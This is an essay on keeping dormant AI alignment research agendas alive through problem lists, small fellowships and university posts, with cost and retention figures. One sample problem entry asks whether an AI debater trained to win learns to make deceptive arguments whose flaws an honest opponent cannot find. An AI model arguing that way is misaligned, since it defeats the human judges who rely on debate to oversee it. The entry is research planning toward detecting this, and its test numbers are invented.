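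Kirby published a list of about 80 topology problems in 1978. The field advanced so fast that the list was nearly outdated within a few years, but he didn't start to overhaul it until 1993. His second list, with 415 problems, came out in 1997. One topologist told Quanta Magazine that her adviser gave her a copy soon after her qualifying exams to show her which problems people cared about. Daniel Ruberman and İnanç Baykur began collecting problems for the third list, K3, around 2013, and the American Mathematical Society scheduled the book for June 2026.

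Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of problems that Paul Erdős posed or liked to repeat. Erdős wrote over 1,500 papers, and Bloom includes only self-contained problems that he finds interesting. In a snapshot from 17 October 2026, *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems, of which 576 are resolved.

| List | Who maintains it | Updates | What happens to solved problems | Known effort |
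|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kourovka Notebook | Two editors, with corrections from readers | A new issue every two to four years, plus online revisions | Editors add the answer and a reference, then move the problem to an archive | Unknown |
| Kirby's lists | Kirby for the first two; three lead editors and a team of chapter editors for K3 | 1978, 1997 and 2026 | Solvers cite the problem number in their papers; K3's editors plan periodic updates | Two years of calls and letters for the first; a week's work by 37 people for about half of K3 |
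| Erdős problems | Bloom and Terence Tao, with many volunteers | Continuous | Maintainers change the problem's status and add references | Unknown; ChatGPT helped Bloom with the website's code |

At the 2023 workshop described in Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman's report, *K3*, 37 people finished around 230 problems in five days, or roughly 0.8 person-days per problem. Groups discussed every problem until they agreed on its wording, and a second person had to endorse it before it went to the editors. The estimate excludes later editing, and the finished book, also called *K3* (2026), drew on several hundred contributors.

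At the same rate, a small alignment group could write 15 entries in about 12 working days, though it would probably need longer because many of the topology problems were already well known. A first draft takes much less time. Most workshops at the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), which hosted the K3 meeting, begin with a three-hour session where participants propose problems and a scribe writes them up. AIM's *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026) reports that these sessions produce between 8 and 48 problems. Students can also do some of the collecting. The Erdos problem page's *About this Website* describes a collection of 170 graph theory problems that began as a summer project for Fan Chung's students in 2010.

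K3's editors disagreed about whether to keep the list up to date. An online version would stay useful for longer, but Baykur valued the first two lists as records of how people thought about topology in the 1970s and 1990s. Ruberman has since said that updates will appear on the book's web page, and that a separate group is updating the 1997 list. An alignment group can easily keep its list current and preserve the historical record by saving a dated copy whenever it revises the list.

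### How entries go out of date

A list can go out of date because its maintainer may not hear when somebody solves a problem. Bloom warns readers not to assume that a problem is unsolved just because his site lists it as open, and advises them to search the literature before working hard on it. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine Erdős problems. A team with three months to revive an agenda should do the same kind of search in its first week.

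Other problems turn out to be badly posed, or lose their point because of another result. In rare cases the Kourovka editors have removed such problems at their proposers' request. Some had become pointless after mathematicians classified the finite simple groups. The editors leave a gap in the numbering, so a reader can tell that a problem is missing but not why. For a dormant agenda it would be better to keep the entry and add a sentence explaining what was wrong with the question, since newcomers could easily think of the same one.

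Problems also go out of fashion. When work on K3 began, most of the problems on Kirby's first two lists were still unsolved, but many no longer seemed interesting, and the organisers planned to carry over only a small percentage of the unsolved ones. This may be sensible in an active field, where experts can compare old problems with newer ones. It is riskier for a dormant agenda, because the whole agenda has gone out of fashion, so a caretaker who drops unpopular problems could end up with an empty list.

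Another weakness of alignment problems is that many concern particular AI systems. One question on a 2022 list is whether GPT-3 can find patterns in the text that activates a neuron. Another entry refers readers to OpenAI's Microscope website, and a third is to interpret a model that the company CarperAI had not yet released. The first question still makes sense for newer models, but somebody has to restate it. Authors can avoid some of this work by asking about a general property, such as whether language models can explain neurons, and naming a particular model only as a starting point.

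### Which alignment lists are up to date

Those three examples come from Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Nanda wrote the list for beginners and rated each problem from A (perhaps a few days to two weeks of work) to D (an ambitious idea that still needs planning). He also explained why each area matters, what mistakes to avoid and what to read first, which is more help than most lists in mathematics give a newcomer.

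In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list didn't include sparse autoencoders, for example, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas. He hoped to find time for a second version. But Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority the next year, so a version written in July 2024 might soon have needed another revision. In a field that changes this fast, each entry should have its own date.

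A volunteer, Jay Bailey, tried to track progress on Nanda's problems. *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* says the aim was to help people browse the problems, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. The spreadsheet, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows, but only about a dozen have a dated note from somebody working on the problem. The latest note is from April 2024, and several are from spring 2023. A reader can't tell whether those people finished, gave up or forgot to report back. Bailey had asked contributors to date their notes for this reason.

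*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a journal article with the same title as Bailey's document, reviews the state of the field and the problems it might prioritise. Nanda is a co-author, alongside researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research, MIT and elsewhere, so the article reflects a wider range of opinion than his own list did. It is a snapshot from September 2025.

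The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed 14 problems in its 2025 research agenda and promised to keep the list current. Most are about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other. The team admitted that many were not yet concrete enough to work on and planned to add links as it wrote more about them. In a copy of the page from August 2026, one of the team's main proofs is still described as unpublished, although Arb Research had already listed the paper in its 2025 survey. The team seems to have put its effort into a newer list for its Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million. Entries in that list have a summary, earlier work, new questions and suggested reading, which makes them much easier to use.

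None of these alignment lists gets the regular attention that the Kourovka Notebook does. The Notebook's current edition cites two preprints from late November 2026 that prove a conjecture from the 1973 issue. Mathematicians also have a career incentive to report solutions to problems on well-known lists. John Baldwin, one of K3's editors, says that a letter of recommendation will mention that someone has solved a Kirby problem. Nobody gets that kind of credit for answering a question on a small alignment group's website, so a caretaker would have to go looking for solutions.

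A small group could also ask the maintainers of a larger list to include its best problems. UK AISI's agenda already points readers to two of ARC's theoretical problems, so people who have never visited ARC's website could still come across them if ARC closed.

### Turning a vague question into a usable entry

Vague entries are hard to pass on. In January 2026, volunteers were preparing Kourovka problems for translation into Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. Stephan and Firsching (2026), in *Kourovka*, discuss what to do with entries that only ask the reader to "describe" something. Ralf Stephan, who is not a group theorist, had asked Google's Gemini model for precise questions on the same topics. He warned that these were essentially Gemini's own questions and might not appear anywhere else. The people who wrote the original entries may have meant something quite different.

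UK AISI's 2025 list includes the question "Do obfuscated arguments actually emerge as predicted?" and a suggestion to develop a dataset to answer it. The entry below shows how a group might make this problem usable. The wording is not UK AISI's, and the numbers in the test are invented.

> **Question.** When AI debaters train to win, does the dishonest one learn to make arguments whose errors the honest one can't find? **Background.** In debate, two AI systems defend different answers and a judge decides who wins. Researchers hope honesty will be the best strategy, but in theory a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. If this happens in practice, debate could reward deception. **Known attempts.** Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to avoid the problem. It may need strict assumptions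 about stability, meaning that small errors along the way don't change the outcome. Any experiments, including failed ones, should be added here. **Test.** The test uses 500 mathematics problems with known answers and long solutions. It measures how often the honest debater fails to identify a false step in its opponent's argument, before and after training. The answer is yes if failures rise by at least 20 percentage points in each of three training runs, and if giving the honest debater ten times as much computing power removes less than half of the rise. The answer is no if failures rise by less than 5 points in every run. Anything else is inconclusive. A control repeats the training with arguments short enough for the honest debater to check completely, where failures should stay close to zero. **When to drop.** This question can be dropped if developers lose interest in debate as a training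 method. **Contact.** UK AISI's alignment team, or the agenda's caretaker. **Last checked.** December 2026.

Two teams who followed this entry would probably agree on what they had found, which is unlikely with the original question. But if the answer was no, the debaters might have been too weak to construct such arguments. Somebody would need to repeat the test with stronger models, so the team should record which models it used.

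The listed contact is likely to go out of date first. A shared address that the caretaker checks should last longer than a researcher's work email. Another option is a space on each problem's page, as on Bloom's site (*Erdős Problem #143*), where people can say that they are working on the problem or would like to collaborate.

### What AI adds to a precise entry

AI companies' use of the Erdős problems shows how useful a well-kept list can now be. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problems as a central proving ground for the companies' systems, and says this would probably not have happened without Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs them.

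On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made at least some progress on about 9% of them with very little human help.

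Success rates depend heavily on which problems people choose. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an AI agent that resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems on a harder set of 68 problems, which Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. This sort of test also counts failures, which companies often leave out when they announce that a model has solved a famous problem.

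Even a low success rate could help a dormant agenda. A listed problem used to be useless until a qualified person took an interest in it. Now, at $300 per problem, a caretaker with 15 precise problems could have each new model attempt all of them for $4,500, and might occasionally get an answer while nobody is working on the agenda.

The caretaker also has to know whether an answer is right. Both of those studies required proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. Without such a check, an expert has to read each solution. The Kourovka editors mark problems for which an AI system has proposed a solution that no mathematician has confirmed, and still treat those problems as unsolved. They invite readers to check the solutions, and they delete any that turn out to be wrong. This works because the Notebook has many expert readers. A dormant agenda may have none, so its caretaker could end up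 with 15 plausible manuscripts and no way to judge them.

### Why many alignment problems lack a check

Some alignment problems are as precise as anything in the Kourovka Notebook. The ARC problems that UK AISI recommends require proofs, and ARC's contest has a fixed scoring method. Solutions to many other problems are harder to check because researchers haven't agreed on what the terms mean. For instance, UK AISI's list includes finding a formal definition of honesty, and Lean can't verify that a definition is the right one.

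Researchers can only run experiments on AI systems that exist, so a training method might pass every test on current models and fail on a later system that can recognise the test. AI systems are also less reliable at open-ended research than at problems with a definite answer. A group that keeps only the entries a computer can check will therefore lose many of the questions that made the agenda matter for alignment. It should also keep the other entries and name the kind of expert who could judge an answer.

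### Solving a problem without understanding it

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to the way AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that the companies' push to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

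K3's editors wanted problems interesting enough that a solution could change the field. A recent result on their list shows that AI and human understanding can go together. *Undecidability Problems for Semifree DG Algebras*, by Manolescu and Rozenblyum, presents two solutions to half of Problem 5.16, both of which Google's AI found almost on its own. Ciprian Manolescu had spoken at the K3 workshop, so at least one person involved knew the field well enough to see what the answer meant for it.

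The objection is more serious for a dormant agenda because it may have nobody like Manolescu. If an AI system proved one of ARC's conjectures in a way no one could follow, the caretaker could mark the entry as solved, but a new team might be no closer to explaining how a neural network works. The objection matters less for the question about debate. A developer deciding whether to use debate would want to know if dishonest arguments win, even if nobody could yet explain why. Each entry should therefore state whether the answer would be useful by itself and, if not, what else a successor would need to learn from the solution.

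## Small fellowship streams

An open problem can stay on a list for years because nobody has both the time and the background to work on it. A fellowship stream pays people to learn the background and start on the problem. A mentor who knows an agenda takes on a few newcomers for a fixed term, usually about three months, and gives each a project from it. The newcomers read the main papers, meet the mentor often, attempt the project and write up what they find. Some of them may keep working on the agenda afterwards.

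Dovetail, a small group working on agent foundations, runs a stream of this kind. In its call for 2025 applicants, it suggested projects such as extending a theorem from an information theory paper to several time steps, writing an explainer for a 1983 result, and finding more plausible assumptions for a recent theorem about AI agents. Fellows would meet two to five times a week, especially early on, because the research problems take a long time to explain.

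### Why a stream needs a mentor

The mentor picks a project that a newcomer can finish, notices misunderstandings, and judges whether a result matters. A stream can therefore extend expertise only while someone can still do this. After that, the funding just pays fellows to read the records, which can't restore the lost expertise.

The mentor doesn't have to be the agenda's founder. Several posts in Dovetail's *Our Writings* develop questions that John Wentworth raised, though he doesn't lead the group. Someone could also learn a dormant agenda from its records and then take on fellows. But that person would already have restarted the agenda, and the fellowship would only add people to it.

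Mentors are also hard to find. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings researchers from fields such as biology, physics and philosophy into alignment. After its first fellowship in 2022, it considered running part of the programme with less mentoring because of this shortage, though its organisers thought this would be hard to do well. A group that expects to close should therefore run a last cohort while its researchers are still there to mentor it.

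### Dovetail's first cohort

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, first tried mentoring through a project at AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which volunteers join small research teams. In September 2024 Altair advertised a paid version, funded by a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Dovetail's retrospective describes in unusual detail what the money bought.

Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a participant from the earlier project joined as the fourth fellow. Some applicants had too little mathematics or weren't really interested in agent foundations. Others were so advanced that Altair didn't expect to be able to help them.

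The fellows earned $25 an hour and chose their own hours. By mid-February 2025 they had worked about 1,000 hours in total, roughly half-time, for about $24,000. Altair spent another $3,840 on a website, graphic design, copy-editing, and running and editing talks. These costs come to about $7,000 per fellow, excluding the mentor's pay. Altair was free to take the whole grant as salary and hadn't decided whether to count any of it as pay. Paying a mentor half-time for three months at $90,000 a year, the rate of the 2024 TransformerLens stipend, would bring the total closer to $10,000 per fellow.

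In those three months the fellows wrote four explainers, two posts with small original results, and two posts of ideas they had not yet formalised, but no papers. Altair thought this was mainly because agent foundations takes longer than three months to produce anything worth publishing, whereas a fellow on an empirical project can train a small model and write up whatever result they get. Writing the explainers also left less time for new results. Altair encouraged them anyway, because writing an explanation shows people what they don't yet understand.

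Four explainers are a useful return on $28,000 for an agenda at risk, because they will outlast the fellowship and their writers could ask an expert about anything that confused them.

The fellows each chose a different project, and Altair could not keep up with the technical details of all four. In hindsight, Altair thought some of the fellows would have been just as happy on shared projects. Shared projects also help an agenda with one mentor because two people learn the same material, so it is less likely to be lost when one of them leaves.

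Altair also wrote that three years of research had not yet produced a result. A mentor in this position can pass on the literature and the open questions, but may have less to teach about getting from a question to a theorem. The people in Collins's study who had never built a laser were in a similar position. Dovetail's later work suggests that this need not stop a capable fellow from getting results.

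Altair also tried to pay contractors to write Lean proofs of two theorems that the agenda uses, the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem. Many people were interested, but Altair dropped the idea because it looked far too expensive for its value. One member of a later cohort hoped to formalise some results about reward functions in Lean as part of a fellowship project.

### What a later cohort produced

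Altair extended the first fellowship by several months. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funder, funded the next round, and Alfred Harwood joined as a second leader. That round paid £36,000 a year, pro rata, for ten weeks, with a possible extension to a full year.

Dovetail fellows who started in November 2025 gave their closing talks from the end of January 2026. The topics included world models, the structure of robust policies, and the reward hypothesis (the idea that a reward signal can express any goal). One fellow gave an introduction to computational mechanics, which studies how much information about a system's past is needed to predict its future.

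Another fellow had taken up the project on the theorem about AI agents and improved it. Richens and colleagues had originally proved that an agent good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works. For example, suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. An observer asks the agent to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it chose. A competent agent will choose "more than k" if k is 10 and "at most k" if k is 50. It should switch when k is near 30, so the observer can work out the probability from the agent's choices alone. Repeating this for every action and outcome gives an approximate model of the whole world.

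Richens and colleagues proved this for agents that never act at random and can see everything about the state of their world. Cifuentes (2026) removed both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The new proof also requires the agent to be good at fewer goals. The number needed grows exponentially with n, the length of the longest goals, rather than doubly exponentially. The error in the reconstructed model shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

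This is the kind of extension that a revival test requires, and it took about three months. But the work started from a recent paper with a complete proof, two mentors had already identified a gap worth filling, and Cifuentes had been reading LessWrong since 2023. One good result from a cohort of at least seven doesn't show that a typical fellow could do the same.

### How long newcomers take to get up to speed

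After both the camp project and the first fellowship, Altair concluded that it takes about three months to bring people up to speed. According to the 2025 advertisement, just getting a sense of how the main concepts relate to the research problems takes roughly six weeks, and results usually take longer than ten.

These estimates are a problem for any plan to revive an agenda quickly. If newcomers need three months with a mentor, a three-month revival test without one will end about when they are ready to begin. The test could use people who already know the neighbouring field, or its time limit could start after a fixed period of reading. Cifuentes's result suggests that a self-contained problem can also shorten the preparation, because a fellow needs to understand only one proof, not the whole agenda.

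Some programmes teach the background separately. PIBBSS ran a six-week reading group before its 2022 fellowship began. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) describes three- and four-week taught courses in alignment for mathematicians, with a $5,000 allowance for travel and housing, alongside a three-month research fellowship whose fellows can drop in on the lectures. A small agenda could send its recruits to a course like this, so that its mentor can concentrate on teaching what no one else can.

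### What larger programmes cost

MATS is the largest fellowship in AI safety, with about 100 fellows in each cohort. Ryan Kidd, writing on its behalf, puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. AI Safety Camp once budgeted $313,000 for an estimated 165 participants. The table compares these figures with Dovetail's and with what PIBBSS and Iliad pay their fellows.

| Programme | Commitment | Cost per participant | What the figure covers |
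|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, planned budget | About three months, part-time | $1,900 | Organisers, software and small stipends |
| Dovetail, first cohort | Three months, about half-time | $7,000 | Fellows' pay and services, but not the mentor |
| Dovetail, 2025 | Ten weeks, if full-time | £6,900 | Fellows' pay only |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | Twelve weeks | $9,000 | Stipend only |
| Iliad, autumn 2026 | Three months | $18,000 | Travel and housing allowance only |
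| MATS, 2026 | Ten to twelve weeks, full-time | $40,800 | The programme's full cost of one more fellow |

Much of the difference comes from hours and location. Participants in the camp's 2026 edition worked ten hours a week from home, according to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. A mathematical agenda would need little of the computing budget, so its fellows should cost MATS much less than the average.

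A programme can save money by not paying participants. AI Safety Camp's planned stipends came to $185,000, and without them the cost per head would fall to under $800. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* argues that money for organisers' salaries does much more good than stipends, since plenty of capable people will take part for free. The camp's organisers reply that stipends help keep participants committed and let young researchers do without a side job. If the aim is to keep people working on an agenda, the organisers probably have the better argument, because someone who can afford three unpaid months may not be able to afford another three.

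### Finding room for a minority agenda

Researchers in a small group can mentor in an existing fellowship instead of running their own, and the fellowship will handle advertising, payments and housing. AI Safety Camp accepts a wide range of topics, and its 27 projects in 2026 included agent foundations. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, is larger. A commenter under *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for…* counted more than 80 projects in one round. SPAR also gives several thousand dollars in computing credits to teams that need them.

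MATS chooses fellows to suit its mentors' preferences, so an agenda can get a stream there if MATS accepts one of the agenda's researchers as a mentor. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd says that about half of the technical research MATS supports is basic research, including agent foundations. But Kidd thinks that people who might found new lines of research need 12 to 24 months of support, and MATS at the time offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension.

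PIBBSS has done more for unusual agendas. It reports that Magdalena Wache, in its 2024 fellowship, wrote a full formal account of factored space models, a theory of causality that Dovetail's fellows had also been reading about. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model affects what it learns. Liokumovich planned to keep collaborating with researchers in that area and perhaps supervise doctoral students in AI safety.

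A funder can also pay for a stream directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes a track inside the PIBBSS fellowship for projects on how groups of AI systems interact. One fellow in the track studied how cooperation evolves among language models. This is probably the easiest arrangement to copy for a threatened agenda, if a mentor is available.

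A group that relies on a host also depends on the host's priorities, though. Kidd worried in 2024 that PIBBSS was moving from speculative work towards mainstream interpretability. Nora Ammann, who had co-founded and led the programme, replied that its early research had been somewhat disappointing, and that many intriguing theories had come to nothing for lack of contact with experiments. That is a fair reason to change a fellowship, but an agenda without experiments could lose its place as a result.

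Hosts can run out of money too. When AI Safety Camp was short of funds in early 2025, it told donors that $15,000 would keep its organisers available and support ten projects without a full edition, while $40,000 would pay for an edition with 25 projects. It argued that rebuilding the camp after its organisers had left for other jobs would cost more than keeping it going. The organisers had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no estimate of the cost of rebuilding. The camp survived and asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of the following edition. It said further donations, up to $180,000 in total, would let it plan further ahead, which it considered especially valuable for agendas that return each year.

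The 2026 Iliad fellowships are a promising new place to pursue mathematical agendas. Iliad ran its summer fellowship with Principles of Intelligence. It later added three autumn cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, starting in October, November and December (Iliad, 2026). Autumn projects could cover causality, abstraction or computational mechanics, among other subjects, and the programme also helps fellows write a proposal for 6 to 24 months of further funding. Similarly, a six-week residency that PIBBSS announced with Iliad aimed for its researchers to start new groups or support existing projects with philanthropic money. It is too early to know how many participants will still be working on the same questions in a year.

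### Where fellows go afterwards

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS and PIBBSS. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, and just over 11% had gone on to another fellowship. Clay treats the 80% as a rough indication because he relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements about what counts as AI safety work.

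The sample probably makes retention look better than it is, because people who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship on their profiles. It covers an estimated third to half of all alumni. Clay found 218 people from MATS, for example, while MATS counts 446 alumni.

MATS's own surveys have a similar gap. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil 2024), 78% of the alumni who replied were working on alignment, but only 46% replied. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true figure would be 36%, so it is presumably somewhere in between. In a later group who had received extended support, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and 17% had no job yet.

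None of these figures measures whether fellows keep working on an agenda. A fellow who spends three months on agent foundations and then joins a team that tests chatbots counts as a success in all of them. The closest figure comes from PIBBSS's report on 2022, according to which its 20 fellows and their mentors formed three to five long-term collaborations. If each involved a different fellow, 15–25% of fellows kept working with someone from the programme. The share who continued a mentor's agenda may be lower, since some collaborations could have been between fellows or on a new subject.

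### How many fellows it takes to gain one researcher

An agenda with three researchers who each stay for three years on average needs one new researcher a year to stay the same size. The table shows how many fellows that would take if 20% stay with the agenda (about the PIBBSS figure) or if 5% do (a pessimistic guess). It assumes a cost of $10,000 per fellow for a small stream that also pays its mentor.

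| | 20% stay | 5% stay |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows a year for one continuing researcher on average | 5 | 20 |
| Chance that none of them stays | 33% | 36% |
| Fellows for a 90% chance that at least one stays | 11 | 45 |
| Yearly cost of the average, small stream | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly cost of the average, at MATS's figure | $204,000 | $816,000 |

At the higher rate, one mentor could probably supervise all the fellows, in either one cohort of five or two smaller ones. At the lower rate, the agenda would need 20 fellows a year, and Altair had trouble following the work of four. An agenda with three researchers would need most of them to mentor full-time, so it would run short of mentors before money.

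A group in that position should try to retain more of its fellows before it recruits more people. Some fellows leave because nobody offers to pay them to stay. At Dovetail's 2025 rate, about £36,000 would cover one fellow for a full year or five fellows for ten weeks each. If only one newcomer in 20 would otherwise continue, paying a good fellow for another year is a much better use of that money.

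## University footholds

A fellow who wants to work on an agenda for more than a few months may be able to take it to a university. Doctoral places last for years, and universities pay their permanent staff even between grants. University courses introduce the subject to students who would never have looked for it, and journals find specialists to check its results, usually for free.

In return, an agenda has to offer problems that students can finish and publish. A research group also usually ends when its professor retires or takes another job. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that became an alignment agenda in 2023, is a good case for weighing these benefits against the drawbacks.

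### What the theory is about

Different settings of a neural network's parameters can give the same predictions. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network does. Much of classical statistics assumes this can't happen, but singular learning theory covers models of this kind.

The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower for solutions whose parameters can vary more freely without changing the model. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a simple example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024). If a model has ten parameters and its error near a solution is a sum of ten squares, λ is 10/2, or 5. If the error involves only eight squares, two parameters are free to vary and λ is 4.

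A Bayesian learner weighs accuracy against this kind of complexity. With n examples, each type of solution gets a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where L is its average error and λ its complexity, and the learner favours the lowest score. Suppose one solution has λ = 4, and another has λ = 5 but an average error that is lower by 0.01. The second solution's accuracy lowers its score by 0.01n relative to the first, while its complexity raises it by log n. These amounts are equal at about 650 examples, so the learner should favour the simpler solution before that point and the more accurate one after it. Murfet and his colleagues look for similar changes while a neural network trains, to try to find out what it is learning and when.

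### How the theory survived in Tokyo

Sumio Watanabe developed the theory at Tokyo Institute of Technology. The CV on his website shows that he joined the staff in 1997 and left in 2024, after reaching the retirement age of 65. KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, lists seven projects that he led between 1997 and 2023, but none for fiscal years 2010 and 2020 (*Watanabe Sumio*). He was still a salaried professor in those years, when an independent researcher might have had to give up the subject.

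KAKEN's *Establishment of Information Physics based on algebraic geometry* lists his largest known grant, 45.8 million yen (roughly $430,000) for 2006 to 2009. The database links the grant to dozens of publications, including his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. KAKEN lists a budget of 1.82 million yen (about $14,000) for his last project, which ran from 2021 to 2024. That would not pay a researcher's salary, but it could cover expenses for someone who already had one.

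Watanabe, the subject's founder, also trained people who continued the work elsewhere, so it had specialists outside Tokyo before he retired. Kazuho Watanabe, a frequent co-author with a doctorate from the same university, is now a professor, according to Toyohashi University of Technology's *Watanabe, Kazuho*. Another co-author, Naoki Hayashi, works at a Toyota research laboratory and planned a one-day workshop on the theory for 20 November 2026 (announced in Kyushu University's *Singular Learning Theory and Related Topics*).

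Singular learning theory was still a tiny field when Murfet first looked at it, consisting of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. But statisticians elsewhere were using WBIC, a formula from the theory that helps them choose between models, so they had reasons to value the theory that were unrelated to alignment.

### How it became an alignment agenda

Murfet specialised in geometry at the University of Melbourne. The success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and an early paper on how neural networks improve with more data convinced him that there might be deep mathematics behind deep learning. He opened Watanabe's 2009 book, thought its claim that geometry was useful for statistics couldn't be true, and put it away. He later returned to it, and around 2020 he began serious work with a few colleagues and students. His University of Melbourne staff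 page, *Dr Daniel Murfet*, lists his interests as logic, geometry and field theory, but not learning theory. A mathematician with a permanent post can change subject like this without first finding a new employer or funder.

The group first needed a way to measure the learning coefficient. Working it out exactly for a single model could take a doctoral student's whole project, and Murfet was very pessimistic about doing so for large networks. His colleague Susan Wei and his doctoral student Edmund Lau tried an approximate method anyway, one that takes little computation. To test it, they needed a large network whose learning coefficient was already known. Miki Aoyagi, who had written papers with Watanabe, supplied the answers for deep linear networks, a simplified type that mathematicians can analyse fully. Lau and Zach Furman found that the method gave fairly accurate estimates for these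 networks with up to 100 million parameters. Murfet told Filan that nobody knew whether the absolute values were right for language models, though he had more confidence in the changes that the method detects.

The link to alignment began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel emailed Murfet to ask how the theory might apply to it. Murfet never got round to the first email, and when he did reply, he said he didn't think it was useful. He reconsidered after reading more about the problem and talking to a former master's student, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, who cared deeply about it. Murfet had also begun to doubt whether slow, long-term mathematics was worth doing if AI systems would soon do it for a few cents.

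By mid-2023 he had outlined a way to study how structure develops inside a network during training. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several students developed the idea further, and in October a nonprofit, Timaeus, launched to pursue it. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants to the group totalling $1,557,000. In 2026 its leaders joined with members of UK AISI's alignment team to found Resolution, first announced as Sequent, which aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution has a grant of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The money will support several agendas, including singular learning theory.

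The funding shows that people now take the theory seriously, but not that it will work. When Timaeus started, nobody knew whether the theory's predictions held for realistic language models. In 2024 Murfet still considered it an open question whether the changes seen in small models matter in very large ones. A later progress report, listed on Murfet's forum page, announced that Timaeus had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters.

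### What came from the book and what came from people

In his account of how he learned the theory, Murfet starts with the book and mentions no visit to Tokyo. In the laser laboratories that Collins studied, by contrast, nobody succeeded from written sources alone. The difference supports the suspicion that mathematics survives in print better than laboratory technique does. But Murfet had spent decades on the kind of geometry the book uses, so few other readers could have done the same.

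The book didn't explain what the theory could do for alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel raised that question with him, a former student gave him much of his motivation, and he worked out an answer with several other people. Going from serious work to the outline of an alignment agenda took about three years, which is far too long for anyone who needs to revive an agenda within months.

Once the agenda existed, personal contact helped it grow. Filan took a week off in the summer of 2023 to attend lectures on the theory. That November, at Murfet's invitation, Hayashi (2023) brought results from the Japanese group to a conference in *Singular Learning Theory of Interpretable Parameter Restriction*. Timaeus planned to recruit scientists from other fields through joint projects and hoped to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at Melbourne.

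This example is weaker evidence about how to preserve alignment agendas than it might seem. Singular learning theory wasn't an alignment agenda while it was small, and it was never dormant, since Watanabe was still publishing when Murfet took it up. It also had uses in ordinary statistics, which gave university departments more reason to support it than they would have to support a theory that matters only if someone builds superintelligent AI.

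This example also reflects a selection effect, because people tell the story only because an alignment researcher happened to ask the right mathematician about the right book. Many other small specialties may have had good books and salaried professors without anybody finding a use for them. The case still shows that people can find a new use for a mathematical theory after more than ten years if it has a textbook and a few specialists with secure jobs.

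### How academic life changes an agenda

From the beginning, Watanabe wanted to understand neural networks, but Murfet says most of the theoretical work has been on simpler models, such as matrix factorisation. This is probably mainly because deep networks are very hard to analyse. Doctoral students also need a result before their funding ends, and the exact learning coefficient of one more simple model makes a respectable paper. A student working on ARC's agenda would face a similar temptation to stay with random networks.

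Alignment arguments that contain neither a theorem nor an experiment are harder to publish. The new Alignment Journal may help. It has started inviting selected papers for peer review, and it is looking for reviewers and editors. Publishing there will help an academic's career only if hiring committees come to respect the journal, which could take years.

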